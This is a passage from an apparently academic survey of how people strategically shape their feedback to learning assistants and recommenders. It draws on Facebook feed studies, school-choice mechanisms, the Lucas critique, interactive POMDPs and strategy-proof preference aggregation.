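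This argument covers only what people do for its own sake, such as buying lunch or laying out a report. It does not cover feedback such as pressing a thumbs-up button, which people give because they expect it to have some effect. Requests are a mixed case. Dana knows that the assistant will act on today's request, but she may not know that it will also use the request to choose next month's lunch, or Eli's. If she doesn't, she has no reason to distort the request to influence those later decisions, but she may still word it to get more today.

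A mistaken person may act strategically, but in response to a rule that doesn't exist. Suppose one of the ten colleagues with the travel budget wants 60 and expects the budget to be about 50. As before, a false figure $r$ costs her $0.1(r-60)^2$. What she reports depends on what she thinks the assistant does:

| What she believes the assistant does | Figure she reports |
|---|---|
| Files her figure and makes no use of it | 60 |
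| Averages everyone's figures (the true rule) | 70 |
| Averages them, but ignores any more than 15 away from 50 | 65 |
| Takes the middle figure | 60 |
| Halves whatever she asks for | 103 |

An assistant that assumes she is sincere will be right only if she reports 60. One that assumes she is informed works backwards from the averaging rule to infer what she wants. It will be right if she reports 70, but it will conclude that she wants 55 if she reports 60 and about 76 if she reports 103. To interpret her correctly, the assistant would need to know what she believes about it, and people can believe many different things.

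### Eight years of not noticing

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to resemble the American population in gender, age, ethnicity and income. Since 2006, an algorithm had selected which of their friends' posts each user saw, partly by learning from what the user did. The researchers asked each participant whether a public post by an imaginary friend would appear in their feed. Twenty-five of the 40 didn't know that Facebook filtered anything, though all but one used the site at least once a day.

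Exposure to the algorithm alone didn't seem to make people aware of it. Aware and unaware participants did not differ noticeably in how long they had been members, how many friends they had, or what share of their friends' posts the algorithm showed them. But aware participants were more active, visiting the site 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 for the others. All seven participants who managed a page or group were aware, and all six who had never adjusted their feed were unaware. With 40 participants, these differences are uncertain, and awareness may have caused some of them, since people who know about a filter have more reason to adjust it.

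Twelve of the 15 aware participants had noticed that they saw much more from some friends than from others. Most had also noticed that visiting a friend's page or liking her posts brought more of her posts. They worked out that something was learning from them because they could see a connection between their actions and the posts they were shown.

The unaware participants were sincere, but their behaviour depended on the algorithm. When a friend's posts were missing, seven of them had assumed that the friend didn't post, and some had concluded that the friendship wasn't close. A person who thinks a friend has stopped posting may stop visiting the friend's page, and the algorithm may then treat this as a lack of interest and show even fewer of the friend's posts. A fixed policy can include this reaction, but only if the designer models what the person has been shown and how they interpret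 it.

The participants learned about Facebook's filtering during the interviews, when the researchers showed them all the posts that it had left out. Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 answered follow-up questions, and 21 said that they had begun to manipulate what they saw. Thirteen had started to use Facebook's own settings for sorting posts, which is harmless to a system that learns from their behaviour. But ten had changed how they interacted with friends. Some now liked fewer posts because each like had consequences, while others liked more posts so that they would keep seeing a friend's. A designer therefore couldn't correct for the new awareness by adjusting everyone's likes in the same direction.

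Some people acted on wrong theories. Eslami and colleagues cite earlier research on teenagers who added product names to their posts because they believed Facebook favoured commercial words. They also mention users who thought new mothers posted too many baby pictures and blocked them. The pictures appeared so often because they were popular.

### A music player with three descriptions

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* reports an experiment that varied people's beliefs about an algorithm without changing the algorithm. The researchers built a music player that chose songs at random, and analysed the behaviour of 657 participants recruited online. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart any song. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, told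 another that it would pay more attention to listening time, and told a third nothing new.

The group that heard about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, and the group that heard about listening time rated 6.4. The group that heard nothing new rated about three more songs than the listening-time group, so its members probably assumed from experience that ratings count. A model of people based on how the player really worked would have predicted no difference between the groups.

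The researchers also told half of the participants at the start that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population. Those who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and listened to each song for less time. They apparently gave up some enjoyment to show the algorithm more of their taste. The effect on ratings was about three times as large among people who often used music services, who presumably care more about good recommendations (4.7 more songs, compared with 1.5 among the others).

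Participants may partly have done what they thought the researchers wanted, which could explain why people who heard about likes used them more. This is less likely to explain the effect of promised recommendations, because each person saw only one description of the study's purpose, and the promise also increased clicks on buttons that no instruction had mentioned.

The experiment is strong evidence that people adapt to what they believe about a learner, but not much evidence about whether they mislead it. It counted ratings without checking whether they were honest, and no participant had to share the recommendations with someone who disagreed. The follow-up survey gives some idea of how honest the ratings were. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they loved the band. Another described giving a thumbs-up to videos they disliked, and a thumbs-down to videos they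 liked, so that YouTube could not learn their tastes. An assistant that assumes sincerity would be wrong about one song for the first participant and about almost everything for the second.

The researchers asked ChatGPT to classify the survey answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classified 47% of participants as clearly acting strategically on the platforms they used, 28% as not doing so, and the rest as unclear. The 47% figure had a standard deviation of 19 points, so "about half" is a loose estimate.

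### Sincere and sophisticated families

In most groups, then, some people will be trying to influence the assistant and others won't. Economists have studied this mixture in the assignment of children to state schools. Under the Boston mechanism, parents rank schools, and each school first considers only the children whose parents ranked it first. It admits them in order of priority, and these places are final. Schools with places left then consider children whose parents ranked them second, and so on.

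Suppose that Ida, Gil and Hana all prefer Northside to Riverside and Riverside to Hilltop. Each school has one place, and a lottery has given Ida the highest priority everywhere, then Gil, then Hana. If all the parents rank the schools honestly, Ida gets Northside, Gil gets Riverside and Hana gets Hilltop. But Hana's parents may realise that she can't beat Ida to Northside, so they rank Riverside first. Hana then takes Riverside's only place in the first round. Gil, who lost Northside to Ida, ends up at Hilltop, despite having a higher priority than Hana. If his parents had also ranked Riverside first, he would have got it.

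Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, analyse this game for any number of sincere families, who report their true preferences, and sophisticated ones, who play a best response. In equilibrium, the outcome is as if sincere children had lost their priority to sophisticated ones, as Gil did. They also compare the Boston mechanism with deferred acceptance, in which schools hold places provisionally until every application is in. Under deferred acceptance, Gil's application to Riverside would displace Hana's, and no family can gain by lying. Sophisticated families do at least as well in the best equilibrium of the Boston mechanism as under deferred acceptance, so they have no reason to want the switch.

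The Boston school district published its rule, so anyone could have learned it. Yet Abdulkadiroglu, Pathak and colleagues, in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, found in the city's data that some parents paid close attention to how many places schools had, while others appeared not to. Many children whom the mechanism left without a school could have been assigned to one on their list if their parents had used a different strategy. The harm to these families was a critical argument in Boston's decision to change the mechanism.

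In laboratory versions, researchers assign participants preferences over invented schools and pay them according to the school they get, so the researchers can see who misreports. Chen and Sönmez (2006), in *School Choice*, found a high rate of misreporting under the Boston mechanism. Featherstone and Niederle (2016) note that many experiments have confirmed this, and that these studies mostly try to identify the rules of thumb participants use to choose a false ranking. Pathak and Sönmez mention one such tactic, naming a less popular school as a "safe" second choice. Some participants misreport even under deferred acceptance, where it can't help them. These people know that a rule uses their ranking to assign them a school, but they misunderstand the rule.

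People may also need to know more than the rule before they act strategically. *School Choice and Information* (Pais and Pintér, 2006) compared three mechanisms, including Boston's, in three settings that differed in what participants knew about one another. Participants were much more likely to tell the truth when they lacked this information. An assistant that hides each person's choices from the others might therefore get more honest evidence, even if it explains how it learns.

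Sincere people don't always lose. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) studies large markets in which schools put many children in the same priority class. It shows that many sincere and many sophisticated students can prefer the Boston mechanism, and many of both can prefer deferred acceptance. Some groups benefit from being sincere if others know that they are. For example, if Hana's parents know that Gil's parents will name a popular school first, they might leave it to him and choose a safe school worth 0.6 to them over an even chance of getting a school worth 1 or nothing.

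A mixture of aware and unaware people distorts a shared assistant's decisions when the two groups want different things on average. Suppose that four of the ten colleagues travel often and want a budget of 65, while the other six want 40, so the average is 50. If nobody knows that the assistant averages their figures, everyone is honest and the budget is 50. If everyone knows, the exaggerations cancel and the budget is still 50. If only the frequent travellers know, they exaggerate and the budget rises to 54.3. It would have stayed at 50 if the four aware people had wanted 50 on average. There is reason to expect a link between awareness and wishes, because the aware participants in the Facebook interviews were much heavier users, and heavy users of a shared assistant are likely to want different things from it than light users do.

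### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised using statistical relationships in past data to predict the effects of new policies. Low unemployment had often gone with high inflation, and some economists concluded that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But once firms and workers expected the government to allow more inflation, they would set prices and wages differently, and the relationship would change. Lucas thought this problem mattered little for short-term forecasts but was fundamental when comparing alternative policies, however well a model fitted past data.

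The same objection applies to fixed human policies:

1. The designer estimates people's policies from what they did before the assistant acted on their behaviour.
2. Once the assistant is in use, what it does depends on what people do.
3. From what it does, people find out that it learns from them, and roughly how.
4. People who have found out, and who can gain from it, act differently.

The estimated policies would then no longer describe how people behave. The assistant uses these policies to compare its own possible plans, the use Lucas objected to. A designer therefore can't answer the objection by showing that the model predicts past behaviour well.

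Active users probably find out early, while many others never do. The old data could then stay accurate for most people for years but be wrong about an active minority almost from the start. The usual reply is that people find out slowly. In the Facebook interviews, 15 of 40 people were aware after about eight years, which would mean that about 6% of unaware users found out each year if the rate was constant. A designer could then re-estimate people's policies every year and never be far wrong. But at a constant rate, long-standing members would have been more aware than new ones, and they weren't.

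People would probably find out that an assistant learns from them faster if it served a small group than if it ran a feed, where hundreds of posts make it hard to see what a single click changed. If the assistant books whatever Dana bought, she will soon notice. With three options, the chance that the booking matches her purchase by coincidence four weeks running is 1 in 81. In a group of 1,000, she would see no connection between her purchase and the booking. The people with the most influence can therefore discover it most easily, so a designer can rely least on their ignorance.

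Users do not have to work out that a system learns from them if the company announces it. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) reports that Microsoft introduced its chatbot Tay with the words "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets." Microsoft took Tay offline 16 hours after launch and blamed a coordinated attack by some users. This shows how quickly a group that knew that the system learned could act. It is weaker evidence that the users corrupted what Tay had learned, because many of the offensive messages only repeated sentences that users had told it to repeat. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft built in the ability to repeat users' sentences or Tay learned it.

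The evidence is stronger that people act differently once they know an assistant learns from them. People told that the algorithm paid attention to likes rated about 1.8 times as many songs as people told that it paid attention to listening time. If a designer had used the listening-time group to estimate how readily people rate songs, and then applied that estimate to the likes group, the assistant would have mistaken the extra ratings for stronger feelings. Neither study shows how often people who share an assistant would use their knowledge against one another.

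Designers can also measure awareness to find out when older data no longer reflect how people behave. They can ask people directly, as the Facebook interviewers did, or copy the music experiment by telling a random part of the group how the assistant learns and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. A large difference would show that the assumption of sincerity will fail as the news spreads. A small difference could mean that both groups are sincere or that both already know. Measuring awareness can also make people aware, as it did for the Facebook users.

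If people have changed, the designer can estimate their policies again, although they may respond to the new version too. Suppose all ten colleagues with the travel budget know that the assistant learns from them, and the designer audits a few people's real wishes after each round and corrects the assistant. Someone who wants 60 when the average is 50 first reports 70, and an assistant that assumes sincerity estimates that she wants 70. The designer then has the assistant halve everyone's reported distance from 50. Each report now moves the budget half as much, so she exaggerates less and reports 65, from which the assistant estimates 57.5. After the next correction it estimates 61.1, then 59.6, and the estimates settle at 60.

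The process converged even though the old data were wrong in every round, because everyone was informed and responded in the same way, and because the audits supplied information missing from the reports. In a group of strategic and sincere people, applying the same correction to everyone would understate the wishes of sincere people, so the assistant would have to infer who is strategic.

A designer might prefer to keep people unaware by never mentioning that the assistant learns. Many of the Facebook users were surprised or angry when they found out about the filter. Months later, 24 of the 30 who replied were at least as satisfied with their feeds as before, but six were less satisfied, and one had stopped using Facebook because she felt that it had lied to her.

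## Models that add some strategy and remain a POMDP

People who know that an assistant learns from them may change how they act in response, and a designer can model some of this response without solving the whole game. The assistant still faces a POMDP if the designer can work out how people will act before planning starts, or can have the planning algorithm work it out during planning.

### Calculating people's responses during planning

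Malik and colleagues model a cook who chooses with the assistant's plan in mind. Their method relies on standard POMDP algorithms working backwards from the last step. When such an algorithm reaches a given step, it already has a list of possible plans for the later steps and the value of each plan in every hidden state, so it can calculate what the cook would do.

Let $s$ be the hidden state, which consists of the visible state and θ. A plan σ consists of the assistant's action $a^R$ now and a later plan $v(a^H)$ for each action $a^H$ that the cook might take. Let $\alpha_\sigma(s)$ be the expected total reward from following σ in state $s$. The action $a^H$ is then worth

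$$Q(s, a^H, \sigma) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\;\alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$$

to her. If $\pi_H$ gives her choice probabilities for these values, for example by the Boltzmann formula, the value of the plan is

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \delta \sum_{a^H} \pi_H\big(a^H \mid Q(s, \cdot, \sigma)\big)\, Q(s, a^H, \sigma),$$

where δ is the discount factor. For a cook who makes no mistakes, the sum becomes the maximum of $Q$ over her actions.

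The coordinator has to try every list of her moves, and avoiding this cuts the time and memory for one planning step by a factor of $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$. The saving compounds, because a shorter list of later plans leaves fewer combinations to try at the step before. Malik and colleagues timed both methods in a kitchen with two ingredients, where each cook has three possible moves:

| Recipes | Coordinator's method | Modified update |
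|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the factor for one step is 3³ = 27, but the whole calculation was about 3,500 times faster.

In the solution for a three-ingredient kitchen, a cook who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich starts by doing nothing, because taking bread or meat would be more likely to confuse the assistant. The pair always made the right meal. An assistant that modelled the cook as working alone got up to half the meals wrong.

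### When a bad plan is useful

Malik and colleagues prove that their update finds the best plan for a person who makes no mistakes. They also use it for noisy people, but the proof doesn't cover them, and the update can miss the best plan for them. To keep the list of plans short, the algorithm drops any later plan that the assistant would never prefer, whatever it believed. This does no harm if the person shares the assistant's reward and makes no mistakes, because she responds in the way that is best for both, so replacing a bad later plan with a better one can't lower the total reward.

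A noisy person may make more mistakes when the assistant has a better plan for what happens afterwards. Suppose she is about to add the last ingredient to a soup. The right ingredient makes the soup worth 1. The wrong one makes it worth 0, or 0.5 if the assistant rescues it. The algorithm drops the plan of leaving a spoiled soup alone. But if she expects a rescue and has β = 5, she picks the wrong ingredient 7.6% of the time, and the soup is worth 0.962 on average. If the assistant left spoiled soup alone and she expected this, she would pick the wrong ingredient only 0.7% of the time, and the soup would be worth 0.993 on average.

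When people disagree, a plan that is bad at a later step can still be useful, even if nobody makes mistakes. Suppose Ana can take the last tomatoes, which are worth 1 to her, or leave them for Ben, to whom they are worth 3. Afterwards, the assistant can help Ana with her cooking, which is worth 2 to her and no trouble to anyone. An assistant that maximises the total will help her either way, so she takes the tomatoes and the total is 3. If it refused to help her after she took the tomatoes, she would leave them and the total would be 5. Refusing to help always lowers the total at the later step, so the algorithm would have dropped this plan.

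In both examples the assistant has to stick to a plan that it would rather abandon when the time comes. A designer can achieve this by fixing the plan in advance and announcing it. If the assistant replans at every step, people will expect it to relent, so dropping the threat loses nothing.

### Several people's values at once

With several people, the algorithm also has to record each plan's value to each person, since Ana acts on her own reward and not on $W$. This takes $N$ sets of values per plan instead of one, plus another for $W$ if $W$ isn't a sum of the individual rewards.

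The people's noisy responses must also be consistent with one another, as in a quantal response equilibrium, and more than one set of responses may be consistent. Suppose two colleagues choose between noodles and pizza at the same moment, and each gets 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. With β = 5, their responses are consistent if each chooses noodles 50% of the time, if each does so 99.3% of the time, or if each does so 0.7% of the time. The plan has a different value in each case, so the designer has to decide which set of responses to expect.

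Another obstacle is that Ana doesn't know what Ben wants. The single cook knows the whole hidden state, so once the plan is fixed, her choice doesn't depend on what the assistant believes. Ana's choice, however, depends on how likely she thinks it is that Ben wants soup. If she sees only what the assistant sees, her estimate is the same as the assistant's belief about Ben, which depends on earlier steps that a backward calculation hasn't reached yet. The update therefore carries over only to people who know one another's wishes, such as a couple who have cooked together for years, and even then the designer must handle threats and multiple equilibria.

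### Reasoning to a limited depth

A simpler way to include strategy is to assume that people respond to a basic assistant that takes them literally, rather than the one being designed. The designer works out people's best replies to the literal assistant, then plans against those replies. The way people reply is fixed before this final planning starts, so the problem is again a POMDP. The state has to include the belief that the literal assistant would hold, which anyone can calculate from the public record.

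*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026) shows how much one such round can achieve with a single person. A person and an assistant take turns placing blocks, starting from a stack of two. Shape A needs two blocks beside the stack, while shape B needs one beside it and one on top. Each correctly placed block earns 1 and each misplaced one loses 1. Acting alone, a person who wants A would place her block beside the stack, and one who wants B would be equally likely to place it beside the stack or on top.

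Suppose the literal assistant starts with a 20% belief in A. If she puts her block beside the stack, its belief in A rises only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3, so it puts its own block on top. If she puts hers on top, it is certain that she wants B and puts its block beside the stack. Both sequences produce shape B, so someone who wants A can't get it, even if the assistant assumes she never makes a mistake.

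Now suppose the literal assistant is slightly noisy, and the person knows this. After the person places a block beside the stack, the assistant will sometimes add a second one there, which is wrong for B, so someone who wants B does better to start on top. If the assistant's β is 1 and the person's is 5, someone who wants B starts beside the stack about 10% of the time, and someone who wants A does so 99% of the time. An assistant that plans for people who behave this way raises its belief in A to 0.71 when it sees a block beside the stack, and it builds A. The paper proves that as the person's mistakes vanish, this belief approaches 1 for any starting belief in A above zero.

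It also proves that one round is enough to solve the whole game when signals are free, meaning that the person can reveal any goal through her moves without losing any reward. The proof compares the pair with a team in which the assistant knows the goal from the start. No pair can do better than that team, and since both players have the same reward, neither can gain by deviating. Like Milli and Dragan's proof, this one needs the shared reward, so it doesn't extend to people who disagree.

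With the shared travel budget, one round can make the assistant's estimates wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose the assistant assumes that each of the ten colleagues multiplies their distance from the average by $K$, so it divides every reported distance by $K$. Each report then moves the budget by $1/(nK)$, and the best reply is to multiply one's distance by $1 + 1/(ncK)$, where $c$ again sets the penalty for a false figure. With $c = 0.1$, repeated corrections settle quickly. The table shows the result for $c = 0.01$, for a person who wants 60 when the average is 50.

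| Exaggeration the assistant corrects for | Exaggeration that is then people's best reply | The assistant's estimate of her wish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (takes people literally) | 11 | 160 |
| 11 | 1.9 | 51.7 |
| 1.9 | 6.2 | 82.7 |
| 6.2 | 2.6 | 54.2 |

The estimates approach 60 slowly, alternating between too high and too low. A limited-depth model is right only if people reason exactly one step fewer than the assistant. When false reports are easy to make, being off by one step leads to large errors.

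When one person and the assistant share a reward, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid this chase by having the two sides adapt at different speeds. The person's learning method rarely changes her policy, and the assistant's method quickly catches up after each change. The loss from learning separately then depends on how often her policy changes and how well the assistant tracks it. Real users follow no prescribed method, but the result suggests that frequent re-estimation works better with people who change their behaviour only occasionally.

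### Interactive POMDPs

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005) includes strategic reasoning in the planning problem. The paper notes that an ordinary POMDP can represent other decision-makers only as noise in the environment. In its example, a player faces two doors, one hiding a prize worth 10 and the other a tiger worth −100. Listening has a reward of −1, and she hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. Whenever anyone opens a door, the tiger's position is reset at random.

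If a player is alone and hears two growls from the left, the tiger is on the left with probability 97%, and opening the right door is worth 6.7 on average. If a second player is present and she treats him as noise that opens a door on 20% of turns, the probability falls to 95% and the value to 4.8. With a model of him, she could predict when he has heard enough to open a door, and check the prediction by listening for the creak of the hinges.

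An interactive POMDP adds a model of every other decision-maker to the hidden state. The model may be a simple rule, such as choosing at random, or it may include beliefs, preferences and rational choice. One person's beliefs may be about another's beliefs, which may be about the first person's, and so on without end, so the problem generally can't be solved exactly. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit the number of levels, so that a planner at level 0 treats others as noise and a planner at level $l$ considers models of others up to level $l-1$. With $M$ models at each level, planning requires solving on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs, or about 1,000 for ten models and three levels.

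The assistance POMDP with sincere people is a simple case of this, in which the assistant has a belief about each person's θ but the people have no beliefs about the assistant. With more levels, the assistant can represent people who exaggerate to a literal assistant, people who expect it to correct for exaggeration, and so on, and assign a probability to each. Unlike the assistant in the table, it would not have to assume a single level. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) notes that the approach extends directly to more than two decision-makers. With several people, however, each person's model also has to contain models of the others, so the number of cases grows quickly.

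Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge that a planner of any finite level can fail to predict a more sophisticated one. Adding levels doesn't remove this limit, because a planner that could model everyone would also have to model their models of it. This leads to the kind of self-reference found in Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also assume that no one can directly change another's beliefs or rewards, so their model doesn't cover an assistant that changes Eli's tastes by feeding him noodles for ten days.

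*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) assumes that the other decision-maker plans as if everyone could see everything, so the computation needed to predict him grows only linearly with the depth of reasoning. The assumption suits two robots that can see each other well, but not an assistant that is learning people's wishes, because a person who thought the assistant could already see her θ would have no reason to exaggerate or teach.

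### Hidden types

An assistant may serve sincere and strategic people at the same time. The designer can give each person $i$ a hidden type $t_i$, such as "sincere" or "exaggerates to an assistant that averages", as well as a reward parameter $\theta_i$. The assistant then uses the same Bayes' rule to update a belief over pairs $(\theta_i, t_i)$, and its beliefs about different people remain separate under the same conditions as before. Each type must act by a fixed rule, so a strategic type must respond to a specified assistant, such as the literal one.

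*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) uses this approach for a single person with unknown biases. The assistant only gives advice. The person picks an option by the Boltzmann formula, then compares it with the recommended one and switches with a probability that depends on how much better the recommendation seems to her. If she turns down a museum on a day trip, she may dislike museums or may overestimate how long it takes to get there. The assistant can find out which by recommending a museum next door, and its planning algorithm takes into account what each recommendation would reveal. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing a shop's stock, people got better results from an assistant that inferred their biases than from one that ignored them.

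The assistant can tell two explanations of a person apart only if they predict different behaviour in some situation it will observe. With the travel budget, it can create such a situation by changing the group size. Suppose $c = 0.1$ and the budget is expected to be 50. A person who reports 70 in a group of ten may want 70, or may want 60 and be exaggerating. In a group of 40, she would still report 70 if sincere, but only 62.5 if strategic. If answers scatter around these figures with a standard deviation of 5, one answer in the larger group typically multiplies the odds in favour of the true explanation by about 3, and three answers multiply them by about 29.

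If the assistant can't vary the situation, only its starting assumptions can separate the types. Suppose it believes that wishes follow a bell curve around 50 with a standard deviation of 15, and that a person is as likely to be strategic as sincere. When the expected budget is 56.9, a report of 103 comes from either a strategic person who wants 80 or a sincere one who wants 103. The assistant will favour the strategic explanation by about 35 to 1, because it expects few people to want 103. If the person is in fact sincere, it will underestimate her wish by 23, and she can't correct this by repeating herself.

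Types may also change once people learn how the assistant sorts them. A strategic person who knew that it compared her answers across groups would gain by reporting 70 in both. Such tests are therefore most reliable when the person doesn't expect them, or when the test is a decision that affects only her and that she knows the assistant won't use again.

### Rules that make sincerity the best reply

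A designer can also keep the sincere model and choose a decision rule that gives people no reason to be insincere. Taking the median of people's figures does this for the travel budget, as choosing the middle batch did for the office supplies.

This protection can increase the total loss. Take the four frequent travellers who want 65 and their six colleagues who want 40. The average of 50 minimises the total squared loss, at 1,500, while the median of 40 gives a loss of 2,500. If only the travellers exaggerate and the assistant averages, the budget of 54.3 (for $c = 0.1$) gives a loss of about 1,684, so using the median does more harm here than the exaggeration. The median is better only when $c$ is below 0.02, which means that false figures are very easy to give.

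Other ways of combining people's wishes are open to manipulation too. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example for an assistant that maximises the reward of whoever does worst. The first of two raters cares only about feature 1 of a response, and the second cares equally about features 1 and 2. Response $a$ contains half a unit of each feature, and response $b$ contains three quarters of a unit of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both raters are honest, the assistant picks $a$, which is worth 0.5 to each. If the first rater pretends to dislike feature 2, the assistant picks $b$, which is worth 0.75 to her and 0.375 to the other.

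Their proof that a strategy-proof method can do $k$ times worse than the best policy with $k$ raters uses a case like the following. Suppose ten colleagues each have a favourite restaurant that is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others. They all share a second choice worth almost 1 to each of them, so booking it gives a total of almost 10. By Gibbard's theorem, a strategy-proof method can only be a random mixture of rules that each either follow one person or choose between two fixed options. Following one person gives a total of about 1. With enough restaurants, the fixed pairs will hardly ever include the shared second choice.

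To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem. They assume that the assistant can raise or lower the average amount of each feature without affecting the others, so the best policy depends only on whether each feature's weight is positive or negative. Their method estimates every rater's weights from her comparisons, takes the median for each feature, and picks the policy that does best when it allows for errors in the estimates. If a rater wants longer answers and the median rater doesn't, nothing she reports can change the sign of the median. Honesty would be exactly optimal if she could state her weights directly, but the method infers them from noisy comparisons, so estimation errors can flip a sign and she may gain a little by misreporting. The upper limit on that gain halves if she makes four times as many comparisons.

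The welfare guarantee is weaker than it looks. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the welfare loss by two terms. The first shrinks as the number of raters grows, provided the median taste approaches the mean, which happens if tastes are spread evenly around the mean but not in general. The second grows with the number of raters unless each rater's number of comparisons grows as the square of the number of raters. To see how the first term can fail to shrink, suppose 60% of raters mildly prefer short answers (a weight of −0.1 on length) and 40% strongly prefer long ones (a weight of 1). The mean weight is 0.34, so long answers are better overall. But the median is −0.1, so the method gives short answers, however many raters there are.

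Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set aside the estimation problem and ask which procedures are strategy-proof when people report their weights directly. They show that a procedure is strategy-proof exactly when it works like a menu. The other people's reports determine which behaviours are on a person's menu, and the assistant adopts the one her own report ranks highest. The same behaviour must be everyone's favourite from their own menu. This result doesn't show how to construct such menus, and fully describing the strategy-proof procedures is an open problem even for lotteries over a finite list of options.

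Two kinds of procedure are known to work. One takes a separate vote on each question the assistant will face, and the other follows the preferences of one person drawn at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can match the random draw's average results. Both procedures ignore how strongly people feel, so the 60% who mildly prefer short answers would also win a vote on length.

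*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method that allows some manipulation but limits how much a group can gain by it. Under this method, each group does best to name its true favourite. But this result assumes that a group cares only about the probability that the assistant picks its favourite. Dana had reason to vote for pizza because she preferred it to tacos, and the assumption leaves out such reasons.

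These guarantees also apply to reports that the assistant uses once. An assistant that plans over many steps can lose them even if each step is strategy-proof. Suppose three colleagues choose lunch in two majority votes, first between noodles and pizza, then between the winner and tacos. The first colleague prefers noodles over pizza over tacos; the second, tacos over noodles over pizza; and the third, pizza over tacos over noodles. If everyone votes sincerely, noodles win the first vote and then lose to tacos, which the first colleague likes least. If she votes for pizza in the first round, pizza wins both votes. Neither vote on its own gives anyone a reason to lie, but the first determines the options in the second. In the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, voting on each question separately avoids this problem only because the answer to one question doesn't affect which others come up.

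An assistant that relies on such a rule therefore has to maximise $W$ in the assistance POMDP only over plans under which sincerity remains each person's best reply. To check a plan, the designer has to work out what each person could gain by acting insincerely, over all the steps that her action might affect.
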